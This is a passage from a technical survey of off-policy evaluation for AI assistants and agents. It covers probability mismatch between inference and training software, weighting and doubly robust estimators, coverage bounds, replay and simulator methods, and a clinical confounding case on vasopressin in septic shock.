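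The same difference in log-odds changes the probability of an almost certain token proportionally less. A difference of 0.29 changes a probability of 0.3 by roughly a quarter, but a probability of 0.99 by about 0.3%. For the tool decision on a hard task, it could turn the true probability of a call, 0.9, into 0.87. The weight of a call would then hardly change, but that of an unaided attempt would fall from 10 to 7.7.

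Rare large errors can do more damage. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports sequences in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 when the model generated it and about 0.01 when the training software recomputed it, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001. Dividing by the recomputed probability would make the weight of such a sequence about 40 times too large.

These measurements come from reinforcement learning, where the mismatch can ruin a training run. The inference engine built for the zero-mismatch study reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. With it, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model rose to 0.753, whereas with ordinary vLLM the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. An evaluator does not update the model but uses the same kind of probability ratio. The evaluator can avoid the error in the denominator by using an engine that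 reproduces the original probabilities exactly, or by storing those probabilities. The probabilities in the numerator have to match those of the engine that will run the target policy.

Updates to the model add another error. Li and colleagues separate the two by computing a third probability, using the old parameters in the training software:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q}=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

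Here $q$ is the probability that the inference engine used. The first term on the right comes from the update and the second from the software. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-1.7B on text from a copy that kept its original parameters. By step 11, the ratios between new and old probabilities were so uneven that the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would give as much information) was less than half the actual number of records. An analyst who recomputes probabilities with a slightly newer version of the assistant may therefore be describing quite a different behaviour policy.

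The software term stayed roughly constant over the 40 steps that Li and colleagues studied. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in longer runs the mismatch grew as training became unstable, with a collapse at around step 300. Smaller updates suppressed the mismatch, which suggests that it depends on the model's parameters as well as on the software. A developer who has measured a small mismatch for one version should measure it again for the next.

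### Small errors in long answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so errors in the tokens' log-probabilities add up. If each recomputed log-probability is 0.001 too low, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is too large by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. For 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 22,000. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that in long agent runs the accumulated differences can make these weights span several orders of magnitude.

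Rounding errors cancel only in part. The inference engine samples tokens from its own probabilities, so the other engine tends to give the logged tokens lower probabilities. The average of $\log p-\log q$ over the logged tokens is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is negative unless they are identical. For small errors with standard deviation $s$, this average is about $-s^2/2$, so a standard deviation of 0.045 produces a systematic error of about 0.001.

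That is realistic for the mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured. About 23% of its tokens had a probability below 0.5, and for these tokens the typical difference in log-probability was 0.115.

The factor by which the weights are too large depends on the length of the answer, so the analyst can't cancel it by dividing by the sum of the weights, as they could if it were the same for every answer. With an error of 0.001 per token, the factor is 1.6 for a 500-token answer and 7.4 for a 2,000-token one, so the longer answer counts about 4.5 times too much relative to the shorter one. If hard tasks get longer answers, the estimate describes a harder set of tasks than the log contains.

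The logged-mean check from the previous section can miss this. If the target and behaviour policies are the same and the analyst recomputes both sets of probabilities with the same software, the errors cancel exactly.

Errors in the behaviour model affect component policies much less, because the weights for these policies include only the tool decision and not the text. The error therefore comes from one or a few tokens instead of adding up over a thousand.

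### Logs that mix several versions

A year of logs from an assistant usually contains several versions of its model and instructions. Suppose two versions each handled half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones in the tool log. Version A called the tool on 80% of easy tasks and all hard ones, while version B called it on 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. Together they called it at the familiar rates of 50% on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones.

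An analyst could estimate the value of never calling the tool from each version's records separately, then average the two results. Version A never attempted a hard task without the tool, so weighting its records gives 0.40. Weighting version B's records gives 0.55, and the average is 0.475. Using the two versions' combined rates in the weights gives the correct value, 0.55. The target policy needs overlap with the mixture of versions, but not with each version.

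*Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) proves that, in a large log, the doubly robust estimator with these combined probabilities is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be. This limit on precision is the same whether or not the version that produced each record is known. The estimator still reaches it when the probabilities have to be estimated, provided that the estimates of both models converge fast enough. It also converges to the truth if only one of the two models is right.

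In smaller samples, the version labels can still help fit the outcome model. Kallus and colleagues tested this on two digit-recognition datasets, with one nearly random policy and one that mostly followed a trained classifier. Fitting the outcome model to minimise the variance within each policy's records reduced the error by up to 45%, compared with a fit that ignored which policy had acted.

These results assume that every version faced the same mix of tasks and that the outcome depends only on the task and the action. If version A had handled 80% of the hard tasks, the combined rate of calls on them would be 96%, and the right weight for an unaided attempt would be 25 instead of 10. An analyst can correct this by estimating the rate separately for hard tasks. A difference in ability between versions is harder to correct. All the unaided attempts at hard tasks come from version B, so an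 analyst can't tell from the log how well version A would have done without the tool.

### Why estimated probabilities can beat known ones

An analyst who infers the behaviour policy from the log can estimate the target policy's value more precisely than one who uses the true probabilities. Suppose an assistant flips a coin to decide whether to call its tool on each of 100 easy tasks, and calls it on 56. If 90% of the calls succeed, weighting by the true probability of 0.5 gives an estimated success rate for always calling the tool of 56 × 0.90 × 2/100 = 1.008, which is impossible. Weighting by the observed rate of 0.56 gives 0.90.

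Weighting by the estimated probability corrects for the chance surplus of calls. For the policy of never calling the tool, weighting the full log by the true probabilities gave a standard error of 0.0316. Using the observed call rates for easy and hard tasks instead reduces it to 0.0252, the same reduction as adding the right outcome model gave.

*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) proves that, in large logs, weighting with estimated probabilities is generally more precise than weighting with the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often reduced error for sequences of decisions too. The probabilities had to be estimated from the same data used for the evaluation, because separate data has different chance imbalances. Cross-fitting therefore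 loses some of this benefit when the analyst uses weighting alone.

Recorded probabilities are still worth keeping. *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (Herren and Hahn, 2023) shows that the advantage of estimated probabilities holds for plain weighting, but that a modified estimator can gain precision from knowing the true ones. *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* (2020) describes how to use known probabilities efficiently by adjusting for the difference between them and the observed rates. The estimated model must also have the right form, which the constant 0.7 in the tool example does not.

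Lee and Paik designed their estimator, DRUnknown, for logs without probabilities. It fits the behaviour model by maximum likelihood, then fits the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate, as Farajtabar and colleagues do, but also accounts for the probabilities being estimated. For single decisions, Lee and Paik prove that DRUnknown converges to the truth if either model is right. If the behaviour model is right, no doubly robust estimator that uses the same estimated probabilities has a lower variance in large samples.

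The table shows mean squared errors relative to weighting with the true probabilities, so values below 1 are better. The last two rows are benchmarks with several decisions.

| Test | Weighting, estimated probabilities | Method of Farajtabar and colleagues | DRUnknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10,000 records | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Iris classification | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Letter classification | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
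| ModelFail, 40 sequences | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| ModelWin, 40 sequences | 1.07 | 1.53 | 0.91 |

Estimated probabilities usually helped, but not when weighting was used alone in ModelWin. With only ten sequences in ModelFail, DRUnknown did worse than both alternatives. The single-decision tests all used a behaviour model of the right form, so they provide little evidence about the case that matters most here, in which the behaviour model is wrong and the outcome model has to correct the resulting error.

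### The same structure in preference data

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested that case on data that developers use to train assistants. Each record contains a prompt $X$, two responses $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$, and a label $Z$ that is 1 if a person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The reference policy generated both responses, so it is the behaviour policy. The analyst wants to know how often people would prefer the target policy's response to one from the reference policy.

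The two models are an estimate of the reference policy, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a preference model $\hat g$, which predicts the probability that a person prefers one response to another. For each record, the estimator computes

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat g(X,y,Y^{(k)})+(-1)^{k-1}\frac{\pi(Y^{(k)}\mid X)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y^{(k)}\mid X)}\big(Z-\hat g(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\big)\Big].$$

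The first term compares new responses from the target policy with the logged ones, and the second corrects the preference model by its weighted error on the human label. The sign changes for $k=2$ because a preference for the first response counts against the second. The bias again depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it vanishes if either model is right. Xu and colleagues prove that a policy trained to maximise this estimate approaches the best available one if either model is right and the penalty for departing from the reference policy shrinks to zero. Both results assume that the probability ratios stay below a fixed limit.

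The evaluation was tested on generated film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels, so the correct preference model was known, and the true preference for the target policy was 0.681. The wrong preference model was random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error fell substantially as the number of records grew, provided that either the preference model or the reference policy was correct. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly improved beyond 800 records.

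The training experiments test the guarantee less directly, because nobody knows the true preference model for human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the available reference model was known to be imperfect, a GPT-4o judge preferred the doubly robust method's output to that of seven variants of a standard training method in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On dialogues about helpfulness, the method did best of all those compared on similar data when it used a flexible preference model, but it only matched the standard method when it used the common Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score. Xu and colleagues also had to train their own reference model for this dataset and capped large ratios to keep training stable. A cap leaves part of the preference model's error uncorrected, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

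### Can the outcome model make up for wrong probabilities?

In the film-review test, the outcome model could do so because it was the classifier that had produced the labels. For open-ended text, an outcome model has to predict how people would judge answers that the target policy might write, including kinds of answers missing from the log. Lee and Paik consider a correct outcome model hard to obtain in many problems, so they call a correct behaviour model necessary.

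When the weights are wrong, even a small error in the outcome model can leave the doubly robust estimate more biased than the outcome model alone. Suppose the outcome model overestimates the success rate by 0.05 for every answer, and the recomputed probabilities make every weight 2.7 times too large. The outcome model alone has a bias of 0.05, while the doubly robust estimate has a bias of (1 − 2.7) × 0.05 = −0.085, by the bias formula for a single decision. The correction is in the right direction but too large. Dividing by the sum of the weights would fix this example, but not one in which the errors vary with the length of the answer.

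The outcome model is easier to get right when a component policy controls only a tool decision. The model then needs the average success rate for each kind of task and each decision, and a program can check the results of many tasks. In the temperature example, an outcome model that includes difficulty recovers the tool's true benefit of 0.20, even though the stored probabilities are wrong. A model that omits difficulty gives 0.06, which is almost as far from the truth as the 0.35 from weighting alone.

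## Rare actions, long outputs and many steps

Even exact behaviour probabilities are of little use if the log contains few of the actions the target policy would take. Suppose the assistant in the tool example calls its tool on 99% of hard tasks instead of 90%. The log then has about 10 hard tasks without a call instead of 100. To evaluate the policy of never calling the tool, weighting must count each of these 10 tasks as 100, so one lucky success raises the estimate by 0.05.

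The table gives the average estimate for never calling the tool, with its standard error for 2,000 records in brackets. The true value is 0.55, and all behaviour models are correct.

| Method | Tool called on 90% of hard tasks | On 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.55 (0.032) | 0.55 (0.088) |
| Weighted doubly robust, right outcome model | 0.55 (0.025) | 0.55 (0.073) |
| G-estimation, separate effects for easy and hard tasks | 0.55 (0.025) | 0.55 (0.073) |
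| G-estimation, one constant effect | 0.60 (0.019) | 0.64 (0.021) |

G-estimation with a constant effect stays precise because it gives each kind of task the weight $b(1-b)$. For hard tasks this weight falls from 0.09 to 0.0099, so their share of the total drops from 26% to 4%. The estimated effect is then 0.108, close to the true effect of 0.10 for easy tasks. Because the blip is constant, the same estimate is used for hard tasks, where the true effect is 0.30. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.68 and excludes the true value. If the tool had the same effect on every task, the method would be correct and more than three times as precise as the other methods.

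The other methods' wide intervals are therefore not a defect. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) points out that the best achievable precision depends on the reciprocal of the action's probability, and treats high variance as an appropriate signal of how little the data reveal about such an extreme policy. Giving less weight to histories with little overlap makes the estimate more stable but changes the population it describes. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) considers this unsuitable when the analyst wants the effect for the whole population and the gaps in the data are due to chance.

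A log can easily contain no examples of an action for some group of cases. If the assistant called its tool on 99.9% of hard tasks, 37% of logs with 1,000 hard tasks would contain no hard task attempted without the tool. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (2017) describes a small study of daily aspirin in which, by chance, nobody aged 31 to 35 took the drug. An outcome model then has to extrapolate from other cases, which is accurate only if the model's form is also right for the missing ones.

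The analyst can at least allow for error in the extrapolation. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) notes that plain extrapolation adds a correction of exactly zero, and suggests giving the correction a distribution centred on zero instead. In the earlier example where the assistant calls its tool on every hard task, extrapolating the effect from easy tasks gave a value of 0.65 for never calling it. If the analyst allows the effect on hard tasks to differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval widens to about 0.54 to 0.76, which just includes the true value. The analyst cannot use the log to check whether 0.10 is a reasonable choice.

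Another option is to evaluate a less extreme policy. In the log where 99% of hard tasks have calls, a policy that reduces this to 95% and makes no change on easy tasks gives the unaided attempts at hard tasks a weight of 5 instead of 100. The standard error of its estimated value is only 0.011.

### Fifty steps

Over many steps, a sequence of actions can be rare even if each action is common. Suppose a target policy that does not randomise agrees with the logged action 90% of the time, independently at each step. Then only $0.9^{50}$ of the sessions, or about 1 in 194, follow the policy for 50 steps. A log of 10,000 sessions contains about 52 such sessions, and weighting discards the rest. With 95% agreement, 1 session in 13 follows the policy for all 50 steps, and with 99% agreement, 61% do.

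The doubly robust recursion also uses the part of each session before the logged actions first differ from the target policy. About 9,000 sessions help correct the outcome model at the first step, but only about 720 still match the target policy after 25 steps. The logs therefore provide little check on the model's predictions for late steps in the situations the target policy would create.

An evaluator can avoid long products by weighting each state and action instead of the whole sequence. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) does this with marginal importance sampling, which divides how often the target policy would reach a state and take an action by how often that pair appears in the log. In the coding log, a policy that always plans and always asks for help would have a task on track and ask for help 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% in the log, so those records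 get a weight of 5.6. The product of the step weights also averages 5.6 over these records, but it varies more because it is 8 for the 70% that had a plan and zero for the rest.

This works in the coding log because the score depends only on the task's current state and the last action. An AI agent's state may be the whole conversation, and the log does not provide such frequencies for whole conversations. Marginal weights also cannot create overlap. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* notes that if the behaviour policy never reaches a state-action pair, more logs of the same kind do not guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth.

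### Five hundred tokens

When the target policy changes the text itself, every token adds a factor to the weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures the damage with the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of records if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single record dominates.

Suppose the log-ratio of the new to the old probability has standard deviation $s$ for each token and is roughly independent across tokens. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight is then approximately normal with variance $s^2T$. Weights with mean 1 have a mean square of $e^{s^2T}$, so the effective sample size is about $e^{-s^2T}$ times the number of records. With $s=0.1$, this fraction is 37% for answers of 100 tokens and 0.7% for answers of 500, so ten thousand 500-token answers give an effective sample size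 of about 67.

A typical log also understates the problem. At 500 tokens the median weight is only 0.08, because the average of 1 depends on rare, enormous weights that may be missing from the log. *OTROPE* proves that in a finite log, the doubly robust estimator's correction is usually almost zero but occasionally huge. When it is almost zero, the estimate keeps the outcome model's bias. Capping the weights at a fixed limit is a crude remedy, since their range grows with length. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about training and uses limits that depend on length.

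### A test on 4,961 prompts

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) expected doubly robust estimates to do best on real text, but found that they did not. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The behaviour policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to be unhelpful. Each policy answered every prompt.

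GPT-5 scored all the responses, and its average scores defined the true ranking. A judge that cost about a sixteenth as much also scored every response. The estimators used all of the cheaper scores and between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 reference scores. Calibration uses the responses with both scores to learn how to convert the cheaper score into the reference score. The table shows how often each method put a pair of policies in the right order, averaged over 1,250 runs.

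| Method | Uses fresh responses from the target | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | No | 38.3% |
| Weighting with calibrated weights | No | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 79.1% |
| Doubly robust, calibrated weights | Yes | 94.1% |
| Fresh responses, raw cheap scores | Yes | 90.9% |
| Fresh responses, calibrated scores | Yes | 94.4% |

Random guessing would get 50%. Weighting may have done worse because all runs drew on the same 4,961 prompts, so the same few heavily weighted responses could push the ranking in the same wrong direction each time.

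The raw weights had an effective sample size below 1% for every policy except the clone. The clone's weights should all have been 1, but errors in the recomputed probabilities reduced its effective sample size to 26%. Landesberg and Narayan then replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depend on the cheap judge's score, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. For the policy with the other system prompt, an effective sample size of 95% means that the new weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so the estimate is close to the plain average of the logged responses. The estimates for the other policies are also close to that average, which makes the policies hard to rank. The root-mean-square error was small, at 0.025, but the calculation left out the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies were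 probably about equally good.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of any weighted estimate. They define a region of responses typical of the target policy, based on the average log-probability per token, so that it contains a share $\alpha=0.9$ of the target's responses. If a share $\beta$ of the logged responses falls in this region, then

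$$\text{standard error}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for a fixed prompt and response in the region. The term $\chi^2$ is zero if all weights in the region are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The weights there average $\alpha/\beta$, so outcome noise adds at least $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2\sigma^2=\sigma^2\alpha^2/\beta$ to the variance per record. An outcome model cannot remove this noise, so the bound also applies to a doubly robust correction based on logged outcomes. For code that either passes a test or fails it, $\sigma$ is zero and the bound is uninformative, even though weighting can still fail.

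| Target policy | Logged responses in its typical region | Factor by which the standard error grows |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Other system prompt | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend weighting only if at least 70% of the logged responses fall in the region, but coverage explains little of the growth. For the three policies that differ from the log, $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is between 1.3 and 2.1, so most of the factor must come from uneven weights within the region. Of the three, the policy with the best coverage has the largest factor.

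Errors in the probabilities affect these figures too. The clone's region should contain 90% of the logged responses, and its factor should be about 1. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the effect of wrong probabilities from that of poor overlap.

Landesberg and Narayan simulated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens to show that long outputs cause problems even when the probabilities are exact. For medium and large policy changes, coverage fell from above 80% to below 1%, and the error of weighting grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. But the simulated outcome depends only on the first token. An analyst who knew that could use the first token's probability ratio alone, as with a component policy, and length would not matter. This problem therefore affects weights for whole responses, but not every estimator that uses logs. Landesberg and Narayan think logs may be enough for tool choices,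 short outputs and very similar policies.

Their explanation for the doubly robust result is that the correction added noise and hardly any information. The drop to 79.1% with raw weights supports this. But the implementation also limited the correction by comparing calibrated cheap scores on the logged responses with predictions from the same calibration, fitted on part of the data. That comparison cannot detect errors shared by both versions of the calibration curve. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much a correction based on reference scores would help.

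### Running the new policy on old prompts

The methods that did well all used fresh responses. A developer can get these by sending old prompts to a new model, but medicine has no equivalent because a doctor cannot go back in time and prescribe a different drug. Running the target policy on logged contexts removes the need for overlap between the two policies' responses. It also prevents hidden reasons for choosing a model from distorting the comparison, since the new model answers every prompt.

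What remains missing is the outcome. Nobody has rated the new responses, and rating them all may be expensive. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat the task as one of missing labels. A calibrated judge predicts the outcome of every new response, and reference labels for a random subset $L$ correct the average prediction:

$$\hat V_{\text{fresh}}=\bar p_{\text{all}}+\big(\bar Y_L-\bar p_L\big).$$

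Here $\bar p_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's average prediction for all the new responses, while $\bar Y_L$ and $\bar p_L$ are the average label and the average cross-fitted prediction for the labelled ones. This is the weighted doubly robust estimator again, with the probability of being labelled in place of the behaviour model. The developer sets that probability, so it is known. If 5% of responses get labels, each label has a weight of 20, regardless of the response's length.

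Suppose a judge predicts an average success rate of 0.80 on 10,000 new responses, and people label 500 of them. If the labels average 0.06 less than the judge's predictions on those 500, the estimate is 0.74. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correction has a standard error of 0.013, regardless of the judge's average error.

This protection requires labels on the new policy's responses. A developer may save money by reusing a calibration learned on the old policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan test when that works. The calibration held for the clone, the larger model and the other system prompt, but overestimated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. They recommend checking each new policy with 50 to 200 labels. With calibration labels for 5% of the prompts, their method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, excluding the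 check labels. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on raw cheap scores never did.

GPT-5 produced the reference labels in this test, so the results show agreement with GPT-5, not with users. Some outcomes also can't be observed by any rater, such as whether the original user would have come back the next day after a different answer. The same is true of a patient's response to a drug they never took.

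### When the next step depends on the last

Reusing logged contexts works for a single response because the prompt does not depend on which model answers it. In a longer session, however, the user's second message may be a reply to the old model's first answer, and an agent's commands change the files it later reads.

*The Replay Gap* measures how quickly this matters when one model takes over from another. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, worked on software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. At 30% or 70% of the way through a run, the experiment rebuilt the environment by repeating all earlier commands, then let one of the two models continue. Runs continued by the same model served as controls, since a model can also diverge from its own log. The study included about 900 runs.

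The table shows the share of logged steps after this point that remained valid, meaning the new run had not yet departed from the logged commands.

| Original model | Early, switched | Early, same model | Late, switched | Late, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.2% | 27.3% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large | 8.0% | 73.8% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

About three quarters of the early switches led to a different command at the first step. Errors in rebuilding the environment can't explain this, because 707 of 708 rebuilt runs reproduced every logged return code. However, the measure counts any change in a command's wording as a departure, even if the change leaves the files in the same state.

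The study also tested a replay evaluator, which predicted that a switched run would have the same outcome, success or failure, as the second model's own logged run on the same problem. It was right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. It was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the result was a success, missing three successes and predicting two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

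These are only five cases, and the three missed successes came from just two problems. *The Replay Gap* also acknowledges that it tested one agent program and one family of small, compressed models, with 30 problems per set of runs, and that the original runs solved only 0% to 3% of them. The evidence that logged states stop being valid is therefore much stronger than the evidence that replay would rank capable agents wrongly. The study did not test importance weighting or doubly robust estimators, though it predicts that long runs and unlimited text would make them fail.

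A developer who can restore the environment, as in this experiment, can run the new agent live from any point. This is rarely possible for agents that deal with real customers or other people's websites.

### Weights from similar responses

*OTROPE* avoids behaviour probabilities by comparing the meaning of responses. It needs labelled responses from the old model and fresh, unlabelled ones from the new model. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method then weights the labelled responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. The measure of closeness is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one group into the other. With weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the estimate is

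$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is a judge's prediction, $g_i$ is a human label, $z_i$ is a labelled response and $\tilde z_j$ is a new one.

Because the weights are free, the exact solution assigns each new response's share of the weight to the nearest labelled response. Suppose three of four new responses are closest to labelled response A and the fourth is closest to B. A then gets a weight of 0.75 and B gets 0.25. If A's label is 0.10 below the judge's prediction and B's is 0.02 above it, the correction is 0.75 × (−0.10) + 0.25 × 0.02 = −0.07. In practice, the algorithm smooths this solution by spreading the weight over several neighbours.

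Two assumptions replace the behaviour model. The old model's responses must cover every region of the embedding space where the new model's responses fall, and the judge's error must vary smoothly within that space. The estimate converges to the truth if these assumptions hold, or if the judge becomes accurate everywhere. Convergence can be slow. If the responses effectively vary in ten dimensions, then in theory, halving the error from imperfect matching could take up to about 1,000 times as many labels.

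The tests estimated how often people prefer a model's responses to its opponents'. The table gives mean absolute errors on Chatbot Arena data, with a weighted combination of small models as the judge.

| Method | GPT-4 as target | GPT-3.5 Turbo as target |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

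The token probabilities were unavailable, so the weighted methods estimated their probability ratios with a classifier. OTROPE also had the lowest average error on a second benchmark, but its results varied a lot between the ten repetitions. When simple word counts replaced the embedding model, OTROPE had a higher error than the doubly robust estimator in one comparison (0.114 versus 0.105) and tied in another.

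The smoothness assumption is most doubtful where small differences in wording matter. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts differing only in a negation can have similar embeddings but very different consequences. A developer who can get even a few hundred labels for the new responses does not need the assumption. OTROPE is more useful when only old labels exist, though so far only for single responses.

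### Simulating the environment

For agents that act over many steps, Liu and colleagues learn a simulator from the log. It compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a vector. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, generates the next observation's vector from the history and the agent's latest action. An adapter converts this vector into input the target agent can read, the agent writes its next action, and the cycle repeats. Another part of the simulator predicts the rewards. The estimated value is the average total reward over many simulated sessions.

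The tests used four benchmarks, including WebShop. For each agent, Liu and colleagues made five versions that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, then checked whether the simulator ranked them correctly. The simulator's rank correlation with real performance averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. The doubly robust estimator's rank correlation averaged −0.15. The likelihood ratios between the target and behaviour policies spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

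Five of the six comparisons had only five versions each, so the correlations are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from −0.91 to 1.00. It is also easier to tell a competent agent from one that acts at random than to choose between two good ones. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48 but matched or beat the simulator in three comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute those results to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

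The simulator doesn't need a behaviour model, but it assumes that the learned environment is accurate in every state the target agent reaches. If that assumption is wrong, no weighted correction protects the estimate, so the simulator has the same weakness as an outcome model used alone.

The method also steers the simulation towards observations that make the target agent's later actions more likely. Importance weighting would divide by the behaviour probabilities, but Liu and colleagues omit this division because the probabilities are unknown, and argue that omitting it keeps the simulation close to the logged data. Without the division, the formula does not in general recover the target policy's sessions exactly, even with a perfect model of the log, although they claim it does. Suppose the behaviour policy calls a tool 90% of the time and the target policy 10%. The formula weights calls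 by 0.9 × 0.1 and unaided attempts by 0.1 × 0.9. These weights are equal, so it gives calls 50% of the time instead of 10%.

The simulator draws its actions from the target agent, which avoids this error for the actions, but the steering still distorts the observations. In a real shop, the next page depends on the click and on what came before, not on how well that page suits the agent's future plans. The steering improved the ranking in a test with a single random seed, where removing it lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues evaluate only the ranking, which can improve without the estimated values being accurate. They suggest using the simulator to shortlist agents, then doing a small number of live runs on the best candidates and those that are hardest to tell apart.

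## Confounding in clinical records and in AI logs

A doctor may add a drug because a patient looks sicker than expected from the recorded measurements, without recording that impression. If the impression also predicts who will die, comparing treated and untreated patients in the record mixes the drug's effect with the difference in risk that the doctor noticed. Many AI logs have the same problem even though the system itself forms no such impressions, because people and unlogged inputs also influence what it does.

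### A learned rule for septic shock

Septic shock is a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors first give norepinephrine and sometimes add vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to find a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. The rule uses the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 measurements that change over time.

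They evaluated the rule mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, compared with the 31% who received it, and usually at a lower dose of norepinephrine. With weighting, the rule's estimated average reward was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (interval 15 to 52). In a regression with inverse-probability weights, patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital than those whose care differed (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

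Both analyses need a model of the doctors' choices, and the records lack some likely reasons for those choices. Kalimouttou and colleagues list the source of the infection, the laboratory cultures and the time doctors took to control the source. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add the choice of antibiotics. If hospitals that start vasopressin early also give the right antibiotics sooner, early vasopressin will look better than it is.

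Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledged this risk and ran three checks. One added hospital and intensive-care unit features. Another tested outcomes and treatments that should show no effect, such as whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. That test can expose some faults in the analysis, but late antibiotics would presumably cause deaths in both odd and even blocks, so their effect could go unnoticed.

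The third check was the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Murray and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, meaning that the factor would have to make death 1.46 times as likely and be 1.46 times as common among patients whose care differed from the rule. The usual formula reproduces this number. When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which is 0.90 here. With $r=1/0.90$, the E-value is $r+\sqrt{r(r-1)}=1.46$. The end of the interval closest to no effect, an odds ratio of 0.91, gives an E-value of only 1.27.

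Murray and colleagues also question the reward. A death subtracts 20 points and a lower norepinephrine dose adds one, so small rewards accumulated over many hours can outweigh a death. Prevented deaths alone could hardly account for a gain of 31 points per patient. Murray and colleagues consider the mortality benefit larger than expected, because trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). But that interval includes 0.90, and a trial of whether to give a drug provides little evidence about when to start it.

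### Why an AI log might be cleaner

The argument that AI logs avoid hidden confounding has three steps:

1. The system's action depends only on its input and on random sampling.
2. The log contains the whole input.
3. Therefore nothing outside the log influences both the action and the outcome.

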